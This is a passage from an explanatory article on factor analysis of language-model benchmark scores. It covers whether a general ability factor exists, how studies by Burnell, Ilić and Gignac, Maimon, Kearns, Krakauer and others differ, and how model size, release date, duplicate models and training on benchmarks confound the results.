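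The researcher then names each factor after the benchmarks that load most heavily on it. Maimon and colleagues had two language models suggest the names. One of the eight factors was named "Social / Ethical Judgment", though its loadings give that name little support. The highest was only 0.38, on a test of judging online comments, which means the factor explains about 14% of the variance in models' scores on that test. The next highest was 0.33, on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

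### Testing a factor model

The analysis described so far is exploratory because the researcher estimates every loading from the data. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which benchmarks depend on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks whether the model fits the data. For instance, the mathematics benchmarks might load only on a mathematics factor.

A test of this kind needs more correlations than free loadings. Four benchmarks have six correlations, but a one-factor model has only four loadings, so it cannot produce every possible set of correlations. If the benchmarks are A, B, C and D, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D must equal the correlation of A with C times that of B with D. In the original example, both products are 0.36. In the version with two clusters, they are 0.64 and 0.25, so a single factor cannot explain the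 correlations, even though the first component is just as large.

Real correlations contain sampling error and never match a model perfectly. Fit indices measure how far off the model is. Kearns gives the usual thresholds:

| Index | What it measures | Acceptable | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a model in which no benchmarks correlate | 0.90 or more | 0.95 or more |
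| TLI (Tucker-Lewis index) | The same, with a penalty for extra free parameters | 0.90 or more | 0.95 or more |
| RMSEA (root-mean-square error of approximation) | Misfit relative to the number of spare correlations | 0.10 or less | 0.06 or less |

With a very large sample, a one-factor model would fit the original example perfectly. For the version with two clusters, it would have a CFI of about 0.73, a TLI of about 0.19 and an RMSEA of about 0.57, failing all three. Bad fit is a good reason to reject a model, but good fit is much weaker evidence for one, because very different causes can produce the same correlations.

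### The same correlations without a general ability

The four benchmarks in the earlier example could all correlate at 0.6 even if no general ability existed. There could instead be 1,000 separate skills, with a language model's strength in each unrelated to its strength in any other. Each benchmark draws on 600 of these skills, picked at random, and a model's score is the sum of its strengths in them. Any two benchmarks share about 360 skills, since 60% of 600 is 360. Their correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the number each benchmark uses, and 360/600 is 0.6.

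The other results are the same as before. The eigenvalues are about 2.8 and 0.4, the loadings are about 0.77, and a one-factor model fits almost perfectly. The correlations do not depend on a core of skills that every benchmark needs. The four benchmarks would have about 130 of the 1,000 skills in common, but ten benchmarks would have only about six in common, and the correlations would still be 0.6.

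This is the sampling theory of human intelligence applied to benchmarks. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, demonstrated the theory with dice. He made up ten imaginary tests, each the sum of a particular set of dice, with no die counting towards more than five tests. He and his students threw 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. The results passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson also calculated the correlations that a real general factor would produce in a similar set of tests. They differed from his by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to tell the two apart.

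*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) repeats the exercise by computer, with 1,000 simulated people taking 11 tests that draw on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which are common to all the tests. In one run, a single factor described 48% of the variance, and the data passed a standard test of whether one factor was enough. The average over a thousand repetitions was 29%. The essay also reports that when correlations between five variables are random but all positive, one factor describes 47% of the variance on average, which is within the range usually reported for people.

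Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that Thomson's theory explains *g* by "just assuming it exists piecewise", because if every small element can contribute to any test, each is already a piece of general ability. The share of the pool that a test draws on is its *g* loading in another form. This is a reasonable objection to the theory as an account of the mind, and it also applies to the pool of 1,000 skills, since any benchmark could have drawn on any of them. But it does not help anyone infer a single ability from the correlations.

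If one underlying ability drives all four scores, a developer who improves it should see all four rise. If the scores come from 1,000 unrelated skills, improving one skill will slightly raise only the scores on benchmarks that use it. Researchers could distinguish these cases with an experiment, but not from the correlations, however many factors they extract. The correlations do not rule out a general ability either. Thomson warned against concluding "hastily and illogically" that it was a fiction, and thought the mathematics left the question open.

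## What factor studies of language models found

Since 2023, researchers have extracted between one and eight factors from language models' benchmark scores. Most of this disagreement comes from choices the researchers made. The correlations between benchmark scores are much more consistent across studies. Nearly all of them are positive, and on average they are stronger than the correlations among people's test scores.

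### The first studies

The earliest study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), used HELM benchmark results for 29 models of the GPT-3 era. The largest had more than a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest. Burnell and colleagues analysed 27 of HELM's 34 tasks and left out the rest because scores were missing, two tasks were near-duplicates, or a task had no clear connection with a mental ability.

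Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tasks. They kept three factors, using the Hull method, which balances a factor model's fit against its complexity. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the three explained 82% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that language models' capabilities "are not monolithic".

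The evidence for exactly three factors was weak. The three-factor model failed all three usual tests of fit, with a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. It also gave three factors, with mostly the same tasks in each.

A second method can't make up for a shortage of models, though. Two large InstructGPT models, early OpenAI systems trained to follow instructions, scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, where the average is 0. No other model scored above 1.04, so the factor may largely describe what set those two apart. Their kind of training, called instruction tuning, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. Some of the factor structure probably reflects a training method that only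 some developers were using at the time.

Finding three factors also does not rule out a general one. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. A general factor extracted from these correlations has loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, so it would be almost identical to comprehension. Burnell and colleagues did not extract a general factor from the three. They also did not report a first principal component, but it must explain at least 58% of the variance, because the average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56 and a component that weighted them all equally would explain that much.

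*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a far larger source, the Open LLM Leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. It listed 3,862 models, many of them slightly altered copies of others, so a factor analysis of the full list would count almost the same result many times. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates with a clustering algorithm, dropped models that had since disappeared from the site, and then dropped models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. Two larger samples, with looser rules about similar models, gave much the same results.

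The study used 12 tests, nine of them assembled from parts of MMLU, an academic exam. Every correlation between the tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. Three sets of knowledge questions, on subjects from business ethics to clinical medicine, correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically the same test.

Ilić and Gignac had planned to group the tests under four broad abilities from CHC theory, with a general factor above them. This model failed because its solution included negative variances, which are impossible. The correlations suggest that the tests were grouped wrongly. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 with a set of elementary mathematics questions in the same group, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which was supposed to measure reading.

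Neither a one-factor model (TLI 0.81) nor a two-factor model (TLI 0.87) fit well. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some also load on a second, uncorrelated factor. Here the second factor covered knowledge and reading. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and the fit was good on most measures (CFI 0.98, TLI 0.98, RMSEA 0.09). However, they chose this model after seeing other factor models fail on the same data, and they let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. Testing it on a new set of language models would have been fairer.

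They called the factor "artificial general ability". They avoided "artificial general intelligence" partly because none of the tests was spatial, and partly because language models might have only achievement, meaning expertise picked up in training. Krakauer gives the name as "Artificial General Achievement" and reports that they decided in favour of achievement, but they wrote that this "remains to be determined".

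Ilić's 2023 preprint attributed 85% of the variance to the general factor, compared with 66% in the 2024 study. The difference in method probably explains some of the drop. The 12 tests in the 2024 data had an average correlation of 0.73, so their first principal component must explain at least 75% of the variance. This simpler analysis would therefore have given a figure at least nine points higher. Near-duplicates probably explain less of the drop, since the larger samples gave similar results.

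Ruan and colleagues, also in 2024, wanted to forecast how models would perform. Kearns reports that they collected scores on seven benchmarks for 77 models. The first principal component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three explained 96.7%. They kept three because three gave the best forecasts, so the second and third evidently carried useful information even though together they explained only about 17% of the variance. Using only data from weaker models, they predicted stronger models' results on complex tasks better than formulas based on computing power or number of parameters did.

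### Eight factors or one

Later studies used newer models and different benchmarks, and their results moved further apart. Maimon and colleagues found eight factors among 60 models and 44 tasks. Besides social and ethical judgment, the factors cover:

- everyday language understanding
- working out whether one sentence follows from another
- reading long documents
- following instructions truthfully
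- specialist knowledge
- precision
- graduate-level reasoning

When Maimon and colleagues extracted six or seven factors instead of eight, some of the original eight merged or disappeared. When they extracted nine or ten, the original eight remained and the additional ones were redundant.

The eight factors are useful for predicting a model's scores. For each of 20 models, Maimon and colleagues used the scores on only 12 tasks to estimate the rest. The error was unusually large for just one, a small model called bloomz-1b7. But when they derived the factors from 48 earlier models and applied them to up to 12 later ones, the error was three to four times as large as for the earlier models. Some increase was inevitable, because the earlier models had helped to define the factors. Maimon and colleagues conclude that progress happens within the existing factor structure, but an increase this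 large could also mean that the structure is changing.

The boundaries between the factors are not always clear. In their discussion, Maimon and colleagues say the question sets TriviaQA and GPQA look alike but belong to different factors. However, their table of the strongest loadings lists both under graduate-level reasoning.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also used principal axis factoring, but found only one factor. They analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, taking the scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The factor explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current evaluation, because it means many benchmarks measure largely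 the same thing.

*AGC-Bench* (2026) found a similar general factor in creative tasks. It combined results for 83 models into scores for six creative domains, and a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance in them. Leaving out one domain produced a comparable factor (81.4%), and the result was stable across 500 random samples of 60 models, so it does not depend on a few unusual models. These results don't show that creativity is separate from whatever produces the general factor on other benchmarks.

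### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer used models' release dates to examine whether the general factor has changed as development methods have changed. The main analysis covers 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component explained 90% of the variance.

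Some of that 90% reflects general progress. Later models usually beat earlier ones on everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. All ten correlations were still positive and the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so a general factor remains after allowing for steady progress.

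Krakauer then left out GPQA Diamond and analysed each period separately:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that the factor was strongest when every company was enlarging the same kind of model. It then weakened as companies specialised, particularly after reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived. These models work through a problem at length before answering.

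The 64% is almost worthless as evidence, because with only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would by chance give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for this period as a sign of a second factor, but that can't be right on the usual scale, where the first component takes 2.56 of the total of 4 and leaves only 1.44 for all the others. Krakauer does say there are too few models to confirm a second factor.

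The two middle periods are a better comparison. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models, but with samples of seven, the drop could easily be due to chance. Pooling the models also almost eliminates the decline. As Krakauer added models one by one in order of release, the first component's share on the four-benchmark set stayed above 90%, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%. Parallel analysis found exactly one factor in each of the seven groups large enough to test.

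Even a genuine decline might only mean that the benchmarks have become too easy. The best scores on MMLU were levelling off at about 94%. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, so correlations weaken even though no model has become narrower. To find out whether reasoning models have weakened the general factor, researchers would need to test a few dozen recent models on benchmarks that are still hard for them.

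Krakauer also looked for specialisation beyond the general factor. After removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. The component weights the five benchmarks about equally, so the remainders of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. If the remainders vary equally across the five benchmarks, their average correlation has to be −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off between abilities.

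The pairs that remain positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.59 and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and more routine step-by-step work. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond may not last, since it fell from 0.92 in the March 2023 to March 2024 group to 0.13 in the next.

### Testing the structure question by question

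Most of these studies start with total scores, so they assume that each test measures one thing. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption using answers to individual questions. Their data covered more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different set of tests from the one Ilić and Gignac used. The benchmarks contain too many questions to analyse together, so Hardy and colleagues repeatedly sampled questions and combined the results.

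They compared six possible structures. In the table, a lower RMSEA means a better fit to the correlations. The last column shows how well each structure predicted answers it had not been fitted to, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Structure | RMSEA | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
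| Six abilities under a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: a general ability plus six unrelated ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor, with the six allowed to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits best but predicts badly, which suggests that it overfits the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred the simpler bifactor model. The case for its general factor depends on fit rather than prediction, because a model with six unrelated abilities predicted answers just as well. However, that model could not account for the correlation between questions from different benchmarks.

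Even the preferred factor model leaves much unexplained, and every structure underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. The scores therefore reflect more than a general factor, but the benchmark names are a poor guide to what else they reflect.

The choice of factor structure affects leaderboard rankings. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by their estimated general factor, after allowing for features such as who submitted each model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the official one, but only one model from the official top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

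Many of the more than 4,000 models were modified, merged or compressed versions of a few originals. Hardy and colleagues allowed for this in their later analyses but not when they compared the six structures, so the effective number of models in that comparison is much smaller than 4,000.

### Why the number of factors differs

The table summarises the main studies. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some describe one factor and others describe several together.

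| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the number | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 82% by all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit, after the planned model failed | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% by the general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Best forecasts | 3 | About 80% by the first |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% target | 8 | At least 85% by all eight |
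| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | One factor, checked by parallel analysis | 1 | 81.5% |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | 1 general, 6 narrower | – |

Some studies that found several factors could equally well have reported a general one. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the first component explains at least 58% of the variance, which is within the range for people. Maimon and colleagues found eight skills, but they favoured a rotation with uncorrelated factors, which would have divided any general factor among the eight. Their result is therefore compatible with the finding of a single dominant factor.

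In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would have counted two factors. Parallel analysis counted one, because with so few models random numbers can produce a second eigenvalue as high as 1.92. Kearns found five factors using 4,395 models, and in a table of that size random numbers rarely produce an eigenvalue above about 1.15. A larger sample can therefore reveal more factors even if the models are no more varied.

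When an analysis uses only a few benchmarks and the first component is strong, little variance is left for a second. In Krakauer's main analysis, the first eigenvalue is 4.5 out of a total of 5, so no other eigenvalue can reach 1. In *AGC-Bench*, the first is 4.89 out of 6, and the other five share the remaining 1.11. Under Kaiser's rule or parallel analysis, results like these almost guarantee a single factor. With 44 tasks, far more variance is left for additional factors.

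A factor normally shows up only if several tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor rested mainly on four tasks, three that measured how well a model predicted text and one that tested grammar. A study without tasks like these would not have found it. Combining questions into larger scores can also hide factors. All 19 of Kearns's tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, which Hardy and colleagues treated as one of their six benchmarks.

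Tests unlike the usual benchmarks might add factors too. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models an image-based version of Raven's matrices, and their scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish a separate ability, but the result shows how much a general factor might depend on which tests people usually run.

If a sample includes both very weak and very strong models, the gap between them dominates the scores on every test and strengthens the first component. In Krakauer's analysis, that component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% once progress over time was removed. Mixing training methods can weaken the first component. Burnell and colleagues' sample included models with and without instruction tuning, and the tuned models tended to score better on reasoning but worse on text prediction. Maimon and colleagues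 used only instruction-tuned models, so this difference could not have produced any of their eight factors.

Researchers could separate these influences by reanalysing the existing data. Parallel analysis of Maimon and colleagues' 44 tasks would show how many of the eight factors explain more variance than expected by chance, and allowing the factors to correlate would show whether they share a higher-order general factor.

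## What the general factor of models measures

Suppose that two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation a developer spends on training a language model, and that they share nothing else. They will then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A researcher who wants to know how they would correlate among language models with equal compute can calculate the partial correlation:

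(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

If the benchmarks had correlated at 0.82, the same formula would give 0.5, and compute could not be the whole explanation.

With dozens of benchmarks like these two, factor analysis would produce a strong general factor that simply reflected differences in compute. This would not show whether the language models had a general ability, because more compute might improve either one ability that every benchmark needs or many unrelated skills at once. In either case, the partial correlation would be zero if compute fully determined that ability or those skills.

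Researchers rarely know how much compute went into a language model, so they often adjust for its number of parameters instead. Suppose that two benchmarks each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of compute, that compute explains all of the correlation between them, and that parameter count correlates at 0.7 with the logarithm of compute. Each benchmark then correlates with parameter count at only 0.56, and the partial correlation between the benchmarks after adjusting for parameter count is 0.48. A positive manifold that remains after adjusting for parameter count may therefore partly reflect differences in compute.

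### Model size and the structured capabilities model

Larger models generally score higher on the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated at 0.54 with parameter count. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor, which is nearly the same as a general factor in their data, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In an experiment, Google researchers trained versions of one language model, PaLM 2, with between 3.9 and 16.1 billion parameters, and scores on 27 tests generally rose with size.

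Kearns suspected that the general factor was only a stand-in for size, and designed the structured capabilities model to test this. It keeps the usual equation for factor analysis, x = Lf + e, and adds what amounts to a second one for f, a language model's positions on the factors:

f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w measures how strongly size affects each factor, and u is the part of each capability that size does not explain. If w is 0.5 for a factor, a tenfold increase in parameters raises a language model's expected position on that factor by about 1.15. Size can affect a benchmark score only through the capabilities.

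Kearns also tried the transformation that stretches out scores near the top of the scale. The data covered 4,395 openly available language models, ranging from under a billion parameters to over 140 billion. Size explained 12% of the variance in scores on one of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth, and up to 52% on others. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The example above had the same two figures, although compute explained all of the correlation between tasks there and parameter count was a poor measure of compute. So the remaining 0.48 doesn't settle whether the tasks share something besides compute.

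Kearns fitted five factors with and without size, and with and without the transformation. The table shows three of the four combinations. Lower RMSEA and AIC values are better. AIC weighs how probable a statistical model makes the data against the number of quantities it estimates. AIC values can be compared only between the last two rows.

| Scores | Size | Largest factors, as shares of the shared variance | RMSEA | AIC |
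|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 | – |
| Transformed | Left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| Transformed | Included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 | 218,743 |

The middle row shows that the transformation split up the dominant factor, which had already split before size was added. Adding size changed almost nothing. This contradicts Kearns, who compares the first row with the last and concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, best explained as a proxy for size. The general factor also may not have disappeared. Each of the three large factors in the last row still correlates with size. If size were the only thing they shared, they would correlate with one another at roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which is enough to extract a general factor above them.

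Including language model size in the statistical model worsens its RMSEA but improves its AIC. RMSEA worsens because the statistical model must also reproduce the correlation between size and each of the 19 tasks with only five more free parameters. AIC improves because a language model's size helps predict its scores. This is good evidence that size affects performance, but it is no evidence that the general factor consists only of size.

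The prediction results count against Kearns's conclusion. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each language model's capabilities from the other 18, and used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the missing task to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components, and 3.56 for a formula that used size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. But both did far better than the size formula, which they could not have done if the capability estimates had merely measured size. Some of the extra information might have come from the narrower dimensions, although in the one case that Kearns plots, only the first principal component helped much.

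A fairer test would use compute instead of parameter count. Researchers could estimate compute as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) does, from parameter count and hand-collected figures for the amount of training text. That paper separates the effect of compute from those of time, developer and individual model. It leaves out reasoning models because nobody had published how much compute they use while answering. A factor analysis of the same language models, with compute held constant, would be straightforward.

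### Release date

Developers of the most capable models seldom publish parameter counts, so researchers studying these models adjust for release date instead. In Krakauer's data, a linear trend over time explained from 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K (school arithmetic) to 72% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). That trend alone would make scores on these two benchmarks correlate at about 0.58. After Krakauer removed it, the remaining variation in scores still correlated at 0.47.

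After adjusting for release date, the average correlation across all five benchmarks was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an unadjusted average of 0.82, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. On the same five, the first component explains 90% of the variance with nearly equal weights, which implies an unadjusted average of about 0.87. Release date therefore accounts for more of the positive manifold than Krakauer's comparison suggests, though still much less than half.

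*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found something similar in newer models. The main analysis covers 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, from Artificial Analysis's July 2026 leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The usual rules for choosing the number of factors supported only one, but Zhu extracted three to see how much the largest one dominated. It accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. After adjustment for date, its share fell to 59.6%. Where compute figures were available, also adjusting for compute made little difference.

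It is hard to know what adjusting scores for release date removes, because the date stands for everything that improved in the meantime, including compute, data, algorithms and the training that follows the initial stage. As Zhu points out, the part of the scores that rises with time contains real progress. If developers in 2026 have built models with more general ability than those of 2024, subtracting the trend removes that gain too. The adjustment also misses differences between models released on the same day, and companies often release a large model and a small one together. The adjusted scores are therefore still affected by scale and are not a clean measure of ability.

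*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) compared several ways of predicting which of two recent AI systems would score higher on a benchmark. Scores on other benchmarks were the best predictor, with 83% of pairs correct, while release date was at least eight percentage points less accurate. So the scores have something in common that release date doesn't capture.

Two general factors also missed some of what could be predicted. When the researchers used them to predict a system's accuracy on a benchmark, adding an estimate by a language model that had not seen the scores cut the squared error by 42%. Zhu also found that three factors predicted left-out benchmarks slightly better than one did. This was true even of tests of paid professional work, which formed no factor of their own, though one factor did better than three with a different type of prediction method.

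### Models are not a population

Results from a list of language models can't be generalized the way a psychologist generalizes from a random sample of adults to adults in general. The adult population exists whether or not anyone tests it, and the list of models is not a sample of any comparable population.

Language models come in families of altered copies, and Zhu's configurations include the same model at several settings. Suppose a leaderboard's 400 entries are ten nearly identical versions of each of 40 models. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.3, the usual confidence interval for 400 cases is about 0.21 to 0.39. For 40 independent cases, it is −0.01 to 0.56, so the true correlation could be zero. A large family can also create a misleading pattern. If a hundred versions of one model are good at programming and bad at history, the analysis may show a trade-off between the two that comes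 from a single developer's choices. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by removing near-duplicates.

Companies also tend to release only the models that do well in their own tests. Kearns calls this survivorship bias and gives it as a reason to doubt that the usual statistics apply. It is a good reason to distrust the exact figures, but it probably did not create the general factor, because this sort of selection hides a positive manifold. If two abilities are unrelated and a company releases only models whose total score on both is above average, the abilities will correlate at about −0.47 among the released models, because a model that is weak in one has to be strong in the other to be released.

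Selective reporting could bias the results in either direction. Krakauer took most scores from the developers' own reports, and a company that leaves out its worst results makes its models look more even across benchmarks than they are. Independent testing of every model on every benchmark, as in Zhu's data, avoids this problem.

Developers also design each generation to beat the last, which Krakauer regards as a basic difference from human testing. The correlations between benchmarks therefore partly reflect the industry's progress over time. A figure such as Ilić and Gignac's 66% describes the models that happened to be on one website in March 2024. The figure for "language models in general" is undefined, because nobody has said which models, past or future, it would cover.

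### Shared data and training for the test

Krakauer suggests that overlapping training data might also produce the correlations, since developers all train on much the same text from the internet. But a factor describes differences between models, so data they all share cannot alone explain why one does better than another. Shared data would matter if some models had absorbed more of it than others. The internet contains history, arithmetic and computer code, so a model that had learned more of it would do better on tests of all three, even if the three subjects were unrelated. This explanation is close to Thomson's sampling theory, with pieces of text in place of mental bonds.

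Developers could test the idea by training two otherwise identical models, one with mathematical text and one without. If only the mathematics scores fell without it, the benchmarks would seem to depend on separate knowledge. If scores in programming and logic fell as well, models must learn something more widely useful from mathematical text.

Training for known benchmarks is a more worrying explanation, because it would mean that the scores overstate what the models can do. But it produces a general factor only if some developers train their models for most of the well-known tests while others train for few. Training a model for just one benchmark raises only that score, which weakens that benchmark's correlation with the others.

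*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked for signs that models had trained on the questions in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The questions became public in February 2025, so models released before then could not have trained on them. The paper compared earlier and later models with similar scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems, to see whether the later ones scored higher on AIME. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), and the paper does not rule out a modest effect. The test would also miss later models that had trained on both sets of questions, since their MATH-500 scores would be inflated too.

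The best test would be to give all the models in a factor study new, secret questions on many subjects. If the general factor reflects preparation for famous benchmarks, it should predict the new scores poorly. If it reflects an ability, or a broad collection of skills, it should predict them nearly as well as it predicts the old ones.

### Achievement or intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai think the name for the general factor should depend on whether it reflects ability or preparation. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and cognition. They define artificial intelligence the same way, with computation in place of cognition. By these definitions, a test measures intelligence only if its problems are new to the test-taker. Someone who has studied for the test shows achievement, meaning what they have learned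 in that field, or expertise if they have practised for a very long time.

Studies of people provide evidence that practice can raise scores without raising intelligence. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. After some 250 hours of practice, two college students could repeat 68 and 82, and one later reached 106. But the gains from such training tend to be limited to the material practised. In another study, people who had practised with digits were no better at remembering letters. People who take Raven's matrices repeatedly get about two more of the 36 questions right at later sittings, mainly because they get used to the format and improve their test-taking strategy.

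Gignac and Szodorai then argue that AI systems have had far more preparation than this. They cite a review of programs that solve Raven-type puzzles, which describes the 60 questions in the standard version as too few to train a system on. A psychologist would think it absurd to give someone even those 60 questions in advance. Language models may also have been trained on test questions by accident, since published benchmarks are hard to keep out of the training data. Gignac and Szodorai therefore suggest that the general factor in language models "may be better described as artificial general achievement".

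Gignac was less definite in the later paper with Ilić. Detterman's 2011 challenge to IBM's Watson had two levels. At the easier level, engineers could supply data and algorithms after learning what the tests were. At the harder level, the computer had to take the tests with the data and algorithms it already had. Ilić and Gignac note that developers know they should not train on benchmarks, and suggest that language models may have met the harder condition "to some extent". They also mention evidence against this, including mistakes that most people would easily avoid, and leave the question open.

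The demand for novelty is hard to apply consistently, even to people. Gignac and Szodorai's example of a well-scored test question asks for the meaning of "ambiguous", which nobody can work out without having learned the word. Vocabulary and arithmetic are standard parts of IQ tests, and Gignac's earlier research found arithmetic to be among the best indicators of *g*. In the study of language models, too, a mathematics test had the highest loading on the general factor. If questions that depend on learning can't measure intelligence, much of the Wechsler battery measures achievement instead. If they can, the fact that language models have learned a lot is a problem only if they have learned the answers to the particular questions.

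The evidence about practice also counts against the idea that specific training explains the general factor. If training for one test does nothing for others, as with the students who memorised digits, it should produce separate skills and weak correlations, but the correlations among benchmarks are strong. Either developers prepare their models for all the benchmarks at once, or the learning transfers between tasks much better than memory training does in people. If it transfers, "achievement" in the usual narrow sense is the wrong word for what the general factor measures.

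Some tests also now meet the demand for novelty much better. Kearns mentions that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The competition sets new problems every year, so no model could have memorised the solutions. The models had trained on older olympiad problems, but so had the human contestants, and people normally regard their gold medals as evidence of mathematical ability. This makes a general verdict of "achievement only", based on the systems of 2024 and earlier, hard to defend, though it doesn't show that every benchmark measures ability.

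### Whether *g* in people has the same faults

Several of these problems also exist in human testing. Older children do better than younger ones at almost everything, so even unrelated abilities would correlate in a mixed group of 6- to 16-year-olds. Spearman adjusted pupils' school marks for age, and modern IQ tests compare children with others of the same age. Adjusting models' scores for release date is a similar precaution, but age is easier to interpret because every child passes through the same ages, while a language model has only one release date.

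Schooling is a form of shared training. Gignac and Szodorai accept that education may raise intelligence to some degree, and children who get more or better schooling are likely to improve in several subjects at once. Part of the positive manifold in people may therefore have the same kind of origin as the one in language models. Test publishers restrict access to the questions to prevent direct preparation, whereas most AI benchmarks are public.

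Size and compute may be causes of a general ability in language models instead of alternatives to it, so a correlation with size does not make the general factor an illusion. Ilić and Gignac compare parameter count with the density of neurons, and Jensen hoped to trace human *g* to the speed or efficiency of neural processes. If psychologists found one property of the brain that explained half of the differences in *g*, they would say they had discovered a cause of it, and nobody would conclude that people had no general intelligence.

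The analogy also fails because models' scores change much faster than people's. The 18-point rise in average American IQ scores took 54 years. In Krakauer's data, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 34 percentage points a year. A norm for human test-takers can stay useful for a decade or more, while one for language models would be out of date within months. Another difference is that developers can design a new model to score higher, whereas teachers may only prepare existing students for an exam.

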